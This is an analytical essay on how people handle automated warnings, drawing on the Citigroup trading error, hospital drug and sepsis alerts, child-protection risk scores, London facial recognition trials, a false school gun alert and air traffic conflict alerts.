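*Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, describes how a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed warnings about a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them.

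Hard limits removed $248 billion of the order. A final box then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader had checked the size of the order beforehand, but the check could not have revealed that the number was in the wrong box. A data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price of the index and displayed the order's value as −58,000,000. The trader expected to see this number, but it was just the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign added. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct value.

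Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders worth more than $50 million, or larger than 30% of a stock's usual daily trading. The intended sale would have averaged about $166,000 for each of the 349 stocks, so even one warning about a $50 million order was almost conclusive evidence of a mistake. Missing holiday data may have made the list easier to dismiss, since one warning was that the system could not calculate the order's total value. Alert fatigue, a familiar problem in hospitals, may also have contributed, but showing that would require counting how often harmless orders produced such lists. Neither explanation would justify the override, because reading one of the $50 million warnings would have taken seconds.

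Other people and systems had a chance to catch the mistake:

- A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff telephoned other desks and searched the newswires for the cause.
- A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).
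- Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved 15%. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% during the turbulent markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The trader discovered the error 11 minutes after placing the order, on a separate system that measured the desk's risk. It showed a rapidly growing bet on falling prices, concentrated in European shares, when it should have shown that the desk stood to gain if prices rose. Unlike the earlier check, this system could show that what the trader had typed was wrong. The trader cancelled the order about three minutes later, but by then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

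Citigroup then added a hard limit that cancels any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had used a similar limit since 2013. A trader in London can still click through soft warnings, but doing so no longer allows an order that large to be sent.

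## What audits of overridden hospital alerts show

Hospitals keep counts of overridden alerts, which trading firms lack. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known hazards, and may show an alert. The alert may say, for example, that the patient has a recorded allergy, already takes a drug that interacts with the new one, or has kidneys too weak for the usual dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list, and the software stores the choice. Researchers can therefore sample thousands of overrides too routine for anyone to have retold as a story.

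Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish prescribing alerts from bedside monitor alarms, which start with a sensor on the patient. A prescribing alert doesn't rely on a sensor that could slip off. A doctor who overrides one usually accepts the facts it reports but doubts that they matter for this patient.

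### How reviewers judge an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The auditors typically wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then read the patient's chart to see whether the override met the criteria. If a doctor had overridden an allergy alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before, the reviewers would look for that earlier dose in the record.

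In many of the audits, two reviewers judged the same overrides independently. If each calls 80% of overrides appropriate, they will agree on 68% by chance, so auditors report a statistic, *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two such reviewers who agreed on 95% of cases would have a kappa of 0.84. Kappa in the audits ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so the reviewers applied their criteria consistently. The criteria could still be wrong, and two pharmacists who trained on the same guidelines may make the same mistakes.

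An appropriate override in this sense is nearly the same as a justified one, but the reviewers check only whether the chart contained a good reason for it. If it did, they count the override as appropriate even when the doctor dismissed the alert without reading it.

### Rates by type of alert

Clinicians in these studies overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Where reviewers judged the overrides, they found between 29% and 100% appropriate. Poly and colleagues give these ranges for the main types:

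| What the alert concerns | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The 0% for interactions and the 100% for allergies are doubtful, because both come from studies for which the review lists no criteria and no measure of agreement. The range for kidney alerts is also doubtful, because it leaves out a study in the review's table whose reviewers found only 12% of such overrides appropriate. But the broad pattern is believable. Doctors who override allergy alerts usually have a good reason in the chart, while overrides of kidney alerts and of alerts about older patients are often hard to defend.

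One audit in the review covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know these ratings, decided whether the drug had harmed the patient. They found 16.5 possible or definite harms per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, which suggests the pharmacists' criteria identify the riskier overrides.

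The size of the risk is less certain. In 52 of the 56 cases of harm, something other than the drug could have been responsible, and many of the cases were abnormal intervals on a heart tracing, which are more a sign of danger than an injury. One patient died after a cardiac arrest to which an overridden alert may have contributed. More than four in five inappropriate overrides led to no recorded harm, so a doctor who makes them will seldom learn of the mistake from the result.

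### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) evaluates alerts rather than overrides. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, software showed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists examined 647 of them, nearly all from the most severe category. They judged 535 to be medically correct, but only 105 to be relevant to the patient.

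An alert about candesartan and spironolactone, for example, is correct because together the two drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The pharmacists rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. That rating seems slightly generous to the doctor who ignores the alert, since potassium could still rise later in the stay. Other alerts were wrong, such as those that warned of high potassium because of the tiny amount in a laxative. The hospital had already switched off or toned down most of the software's checks before this audit, and the software would probably do worse without those changes.

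Of the 244 changes the Erlangen pharmacists proposed on ward rounds, 158 came from their own reading of the patients' drugs, without the software's help. A doctor who assumed a prescription was safe because it triggered no alert would have missed many of these problems.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), the largest recent audit of a single alert type, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. The drug that triggered the alert was the one named in the allergy record in only 9.7% of cases. In the rest, it was a related drug, such as codeine for a patient allergic to morphine. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues infer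 that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between half and 70% of the alerts. However, they assumed that patients who had received the drug had tolerated it, and did not check for reactions.

If the doctors were relying on that history, they should have overridden alerts more often when the patient had taken the drug before. They overrode 98.9% of those alerts and 98.8% of the rest. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Nearly all the alerts may have been irrelevant for one reason or another. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as whichever one the software offers by default. This habit also weakens any audit that takes the stated reasons at face value.

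Clinicians elsewhere were much more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% when the patient had a previous prescription for such a painkiller on record, and 4% when there was none. They evidently considered the patient's history, but the figures do not show whether they were right to be reassured by it.

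### What a high override rate leaves open

A doctor who reads every alert carefully will still override most of them if most are irrelevant. At Erlangen, such a doctor would have overridden more than four-fifths of the alerts that the pharmacists checked. Alert fatigue, the usual explanation for override rates above 90%, may well contribute too.

In the Boston audit, how often clinicians overrode an alert was a poor guide to whether they were right to do so. They overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88% of those overrides appropriate. They overrode only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers judged just 3 of the 21 overrides they examined appropriate.

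Even the share of appropriate overrides can be misleading. In an earlier audit of intensive care patients at the same hospital, reviewers judged only 27% of kidney alert overrides appropriate. At the time, the hospital used its own software, which staff had tailored to raise fairly specific alerts. It later bought a commercial system that produced about five times as many alerts, including many trivial ones about potassium and magnesium supplements. The share of appropriate overrides could therefore rise without any improvement in doctors' judgment, because more of the alerts deserved to be overridden.

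The override rate also depends on how much effort an override takes. In the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital presumably kept its mandatory alerts for clearer dangers, so the gap reflects the quality of the alerts as well as how easy they were to override. Some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for doctors admitting a patient but appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

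To show fatigue, researchers would need to find that the same clinicians respond worse to equally good alerts after seeing more bad ones. The near-identical override rates in Alabama come closer to showing this than the overall rate does, because a doctor who was paying attention would probably have treated some alerts differently from others.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Nurses and doctors also receive alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented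 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. MedCity News (2021) wrongly described it as the share of patients the model classifies correctly. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of patients, according to the same article, and Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. These figures imply that only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

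Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said it used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. The Michigan team thought this method too imprecise to help a clinician. The disagreement matters because a warning that arrives after treatment has begun can count as a success in one analysis and be worthless in the other.

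### Alerts that echo a clinician's suspicion

A later University of Michigan study, described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, examined this problem of timing. Researchers took the scores Epic's model had given 77,000 adults and measured how often it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. The rate was 87% when they counted scores from the whole stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

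Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent skill probably came from detecting that suspicion. Its alerts therefore lose much of their value as independent confirmation. An alert triggered only by a doctor's order should not make that doctor any surer of sepsis, and a colleague who sees both the order and the alert may mistake them for independent evidence.

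A model based on clinicians' behaviour can still be useful if everyone knows that it is. Researchers at Columbia University built one called CONCERN, which scores patients by how often and in what way nurses check on them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that deterioration tends to follow when nurses make more checks and write notes such as "seems off", and that the model gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* credits a later randomised trial of the model in 74 clinical units with reducing deaths. Such a score can alert a doctor who has not seen the patient to a nurse's unease, but it should not make the nurse any surer, because it largely reflects that same unease.

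### Later models

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version outperformed the first in every system, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The new model therefore seems much less likely to be repeating what clinicians already suspect, even though its inputs still include medication, procedures and nurses' assessments (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

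Most of the new model's alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new model's true figure could be a little lower, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they received cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to order both. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

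These percentages count each patient once, but a nurse sees alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, where the model ran without showing staff its scores. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when each hourly high score was checked for whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

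Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting the system for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later true ones in the patients who went on to develop sepsis. They used Epic's model without local tuning, whereas all four systems in the larger study had tuned theirs, so other hospitals may see better results.

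Other developers have tried to make alerts more selective. A sepsis model at the University of California San Diego uses more than 150 variables and sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern better, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). It can also return "I don't know" for a patient unlike any in its data. That would help any operator, since an ordinary score doesn't show that a patient is unusual.

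The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a rival, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed and Bayesian Health sells. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this kind of clearance means the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the clearance does not establish that the system saves lives.

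In a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters in five hospitals, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alert. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that patients got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Everyone in these comparisons had sepsis, so the alerts that clinicians dismissed or left unanswered were correct. But clinicians probably confirmed the alert faster when the case was clearer or the ward quieter. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment can fully remove such differences.

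### Adam Hart and the dialysis catheter

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's computer flagged her for sepsis. The nurse supervising the shift told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

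When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. According to an earlier Euronews article, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids instead. In both versions, the woman did not get the rapid infusion.

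Hart is the only source for both accounts. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

Neither article reports whether the woman had sepsis, but Hart's objection to the prescribed response did not depend on the diagnosis. No one can know whether the full dose would have harmed her. But the danger was serious and the physician had another treatment available, so the override was justified given what Hart could see.

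### Melissa Beebe and the leukaemia patient

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed an alert she thought was wrong. It had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure it had not accounted for his leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, she said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his bill, and the test came back negative.

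UC Davis gave the Journal a different account of its rules. It said the protocol was recommended but not required, and that a nurse who thought an alert made no sense should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said it disciplined nobody for an override unless the override was "blatantly against standards of care".

Beebe had a good reason for doubt. Sepsis alerts commonly use the white blood cell count, which is not a reliable sign of sepsis in someone with cancer (KPBS, 2018). But leukaemia and its treatment also weaken the body's defences against infection, so the diagnosis made sepsis more likely to begin with as well as making the alert less informative. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

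The negative test also does not show how good Beebe's judgement was. If Epic's newer model is typical, someone who dismissed every sepsis alert would be right at least about three-quarters of the time. Beebe has also said, in National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024*, that the system misses patients she has sent to intensive care. A count of her right and wrong predictions would be more persuasive than either story.

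Drawing blood was probably the better choice even if her doubt was sound. An unnecessary test does little harm compared with untreated sepsis in a leukaemia patient, so by the rule for acting on unlikely warnings, even a few per cent chance of sepsis could justify the test. Hart needed much less doubt to justify refusing to act on a warning, because the response might itself have been dangerous.

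### What the two nurses could see, know and do

Hart could point to his cue, a catheter, and any nurse or doctor in the room could check what it meant. Beebe's cue was a diagnosis already in the record, but she could not tell how the model had used it. "I can't know why," she told the Journal. If the alert had listed the measurements behind it, she could have seen whether the white cell count had triggered it and made a stronger case to a physician.

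Both nurses relied on clinical knowledge that the protocol did not take into account. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information clinicians have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Beebe had a similar complaint about BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis tried on her ward. Managers had suggested it might help detect strokes early, but it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which she said change late in a stroke. It did not measure slurred speech or drowsiness. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

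Officially, neither hospital let the computer make the final decision, but both nurses felt they had to obey it. Hart could resist because a physician happened to be within earshot. Otherwise, he would have been defying his supervisor alone. Beebe would have had to seek out a physician, and she believed her job record was at risk.

Other nurses report similar limits. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of these, 17% could override the system themselves, 34% needed permission and 31% were not allowed to. The union campaigns for a right to override such systems without being disciplined, and Beebe is one of its representatives at UC Davis, so this evidence comes from one side of a dispute. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Michigan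 who trains others, worries instead about automation bias. He told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

False alerts take up staff time even when they don't lead to unnecessary treatment. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told the union's magazine that following up a false alert could take close to an hour, because he had to call the attending physician and both had to write a report. He told Scientific American that he estimated about half the alerts were false. Kaiser replied that its care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

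In 2018, KPBS described a system that prompted the patient's nurse to say whether the symptoms looked like early sepsis, and paged a doctor only if the nurse said yes. Most of the time the nurse reported a false alarm. The system saved doctors many needless calls and let a nurse like Beebe act on her doubt without asking permission. But it then sent no more alerts for 12 hours, longer than the mute that Tuttle and colleagues simulated, so a nurse who wrongly dismissed the first alert might not get a second one in time.

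## Field records from child protection, policing and air traffic control

Auditors of overridden hospital alerts have to rely on a reviewer's opinion of each override. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed workers on a child protection hotline the wrong risk scores for some families. Researchers could later calculate the correct scores and judge the workers' decisions against them.

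### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history, into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that officials will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The tool therefore works like a warning system that goes off when the score is high and not when it is low.

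The fault arose mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of information the county held. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded calls that gave the worker no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must always investigate. That left 11,802 referrals, each of which could concern several children.

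The tool changed which calls workers investigated. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all the calls it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls was wider than nine points. It was probably nearer 14, since workers investigated calls that deserved the label at roughly the same 71% rate whatever score they saw.

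Workers did better still when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Even when a call deserved the mandatory label but its displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate it as they would have been if the label had been on the screen.

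Workers mostly missed scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as other calls with the same displayed score, as one would expect if they took the inflated scores at face value. The comparison does not separate large errors from small ones, and a score only a point or two too high would have been hard to notice. Still, the study provides stronger evidence that workers refused to rely on the absence of a warning than that they could recognise a false alarm.

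The fault may explain part of this. A worker who saw a moderate score beside a long history of welfare investigations had an obvious reason to distrust the score. Call workers may also fear leaving a child in danger more than sending a social worker unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss an earlier study of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, which found the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

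The call workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who gave the score little weight and judged the call and the records much as before would have investigated many of the same families. The steady 71% fits this explanation, but the rise from 58% is puzzling because it apparently extended to calls on which the label never appeared. Perhaps the tool's arrival prompted workers to read the records more carefully in general.

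The study also treated the model's own score, calculated from correct data, as the "right" one. It therefore tests whether workers could make up for missing data, not whether they could recognise a family that the model would have misjudged even with complete data. Some outside evidence suggests that their decisions were sound. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families that call workers had screened out, so these figures cannot show how many children the call workers missed.

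De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The fault therefore did not affect this evidence, though the evidence overlapped with the tool's data. The workers had time to look at it and had learned to interpret it before the tool existed, unlike anyone hired later. They also had the authority to disagree, since they could skip even a "mandatory" investigation with a supervisor's consent.

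The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

The study cannot separate the effects of these conditions because they were all present together. It has no group of workers who had the authority but not the records, for example, or the records but not the experience. A log of decisions also can't show what the workers were thinking, so finding that out requires interviewing them.

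### Facial recognition in London

Police officers who check facial recognition alerts have far less information. The system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and raises an alert when two images are similar enough. Officers in a control room, often a van, then look at both images and decide whether colleagues on the street should stop the person.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe six of the force's ten trials, which they observed between June 2018 and February 2019. They counted 42 alerts on which officers could have acted:

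| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers dismissed the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers therefore accepted 26 matches, of which at least 14 were wrong. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 dismissed matches, so the number of correct overrides is unknown. Some were clearly justified, because the two images showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. Others depended on judgements about age, which are less certain.

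A few of the control room's doubts were tested by accident. At the last trial, in Romford, officers on the street received the alerts directly on handheld devices and stopped five people on their own judgement. According to Fussey and Murray, the control room rejected four of these matches, either before or after the stop, although it appears from their log that it was too busy to consider one of them. Of the four people, one was wanted and three were not. At an earlier trial in Soho, an officer was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces differed in age, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who was wanted.

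The officers' doubts were right in three of the five cases. Among the other 17 people stopped, the match was wrong in 11, about the same proportion. There is no sign here that a doubted match was more likely to be wrong than an accepted one, but five cases are far too few to show that the doubts were worthless.

The system's similarity score might have helped officers. It ran from 0 to 1, with alerts starting at 0.55. In the four trials for which Fussey and Murray list the scores, all 6 checked matches above 0.60 were correct, but only 2 of the 11 at 0.60 or below were. Nobody could have known beforehand that 0.60 was a useful dividing line, and 17 matches might not be enough to establish one. But the pattern suggests that officers had most reason to doubt matches that barely crossed the alert threshold.

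Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. They first dismissed an alert midway through the third trial, when the system matched a passer-by with a much older woman. Officers were told at early briefings that an alert alone never confirms an identity, but at one of these briefings an officer also described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Officers dismissed matches more readily in later trials, perhaps because they had learned from experience, although the watchlists, locations and equipment changed too.

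The officers' working conditions also favoured stopping people. In Stratford, the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person would walk past them within seconds of the alert. In Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had failed ran after someone, and only a later review revealed important differences between the images. When people in the van disagreed, the practice became to intervene, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene".

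Such a presumption may be rational. Of the 22 matches that led to a stop, 8 were right, and at that rate a stop is worthwhile if losing a wanted person is at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping someone by mistake. But it is the police who lose the wanted person, while a mistaken stop can considerably harm a member of the public. In Romford, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

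The force had intended the handheld devices partly as a second check on the control room's decisions. But street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they often stopped people whose matches it had rejected. A second reviewer reduces false alarms only if both reviewers must agree before anyone acts. In Romford, either the control room or the street officers could decide on a stop, so the extra check led to more stops.

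### Later figures for facial recognition

London's police now report very few false alerts from live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests following deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* says the system wrongly flagged 10 people in that period, eight of them black. Ten people are too few to measure a racial difference reliably, and the comparison would also require knowing the race of the people who walked past the cameras. In a 2026 statement on a court ruling that its use of the technology was lawful, the Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year.

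The false alarm rate of twelve in three million is different from the chance that an alert is wrong, which can be roughly estimated from the arrests. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, about 1% of alerts were false. Some arrests may have had other causes, as at the first Romford trial, where six of the eight arrests did not result from an alert by the main cameras. But many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

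If the estimate is roughly right, an officer now needs much stronger evidence to dismiss a match than in 2018. Suppose the officer notices a difference between the two faces that is ten times as common in wrong matches as in right ones. In the trials, where 36% of the people stopped were correctly matched, noticing this difference would have lowered the probability of a correct match to about 5%. If 99% of alerts are correct, it lowers the probability only to about 91%.

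It is hard to tell how well officers now judge the matches. Officers spoke briefly to six of the 10 people wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers may have doubted those four matches, or they may have lost sight of the people. Assessing the officers' doubts would also require a count of the correct alerts they dismissed.

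Results also differ by place. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other fixtures from October 2025 to March 2026, officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations. An officer who received an alert in Croydon had much more reason to believe it than one on the railway, even if the two systems were equally accurate.

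### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

In the London trials, street officers sometimes stopped people before control room staff had decided. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers promptly reached the right conclusion, but the principal did not know about it.

The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* describes the official procedure. Trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert immediately. If they validate it, the department notifies the county police. If they cancel it, neither the police nor the safety staff should do anything more.

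On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was outside the school with friends after football practice when Omnilert flagged his empty Doritos packet as a possible gun. According to Particle News's summary of district records, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But the principal reported it at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. TheHub.news reported in *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student* that the principal had not realised the alert was cancelled and told the school resource officer, who called the police.

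Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that officers pointed their guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed and searched him before establishing that he had no weapon.

The reviewers correctly overrode the alert about 11 minutes before the principal acted. Her decision to report a possible gun is understandable given what she knew, since even a small chance of an armed person at a school justifies an urgent response. But 13 minutes had passed since the alert, which was enough time to telephone the safety department, and under the official procedure that department would have contacted the police itself. By going through the school's own officer, she unknowingly bypassed the people who had already looked at the image and seen no gun. The police were then apparently responding to a report from school staff, which would have sounded more credible than an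 unreviewed computer alert.

The company and the district both said the system had worked as designed, and blamed poor lighting for the mistake. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, and perhaps of the camera software, which is meant to leave doubtful images to them. The wider arrangement is harder to defend, because a principal could know about an alert for more than ten minutes without knowing that it had been cancelled. After a similar problem in June 1980, the American missile-warning posts kept a voice line open for such corrections. The district instead introduced annual retraining and clearer instructions for principals and school officers on what to do after hours. These measures could help, but they still depend on someone remembering to check during an emergency.

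### False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Alert fatigue caused by false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, has appeared in laboratory experiments but is harder to find in the records of working air traffic controllers.

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks from around the time of 497 such alerts to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took, and whether the aircraft did come too close. They classified 47% of the alerts as false. Among the five facilities studied, those with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often.

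Wickens and colleagues' explanation is that controllers often acted before the alert. A controller watches the same aircraft on radar and may see a conflict developing before the software reports it. The alert then adds little information, and false alarms do little damage because the controller was not depending on it. Allegheny's call workers could also form their own view of a family, from the call and the records. The officers in the London van, however, usually knew nothing about a passer-by until the alert appeared.

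This result is encouraging, but five facilities are not many for detecting a relationship, and those with the most false alerts may also have had more experienced controllers or simpler traffic. Radar tracks also don't show why an aircraft turned. The average can hide slow responses to conflicts that controllers had missed and the software had caught, which are the main reason to have conflict alerts. If controllers had already noticed most of the true conflicts, their responses would look prompt overall even if they reacted slowly to the few they had missed.

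Counting false alerts is difficult too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. Their estimates drew partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, which is reasonable if controllers usually ignore only the alerts that don't matter. But the method could count a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it, so these figures cannot show whether the cry-wolf effect exists.

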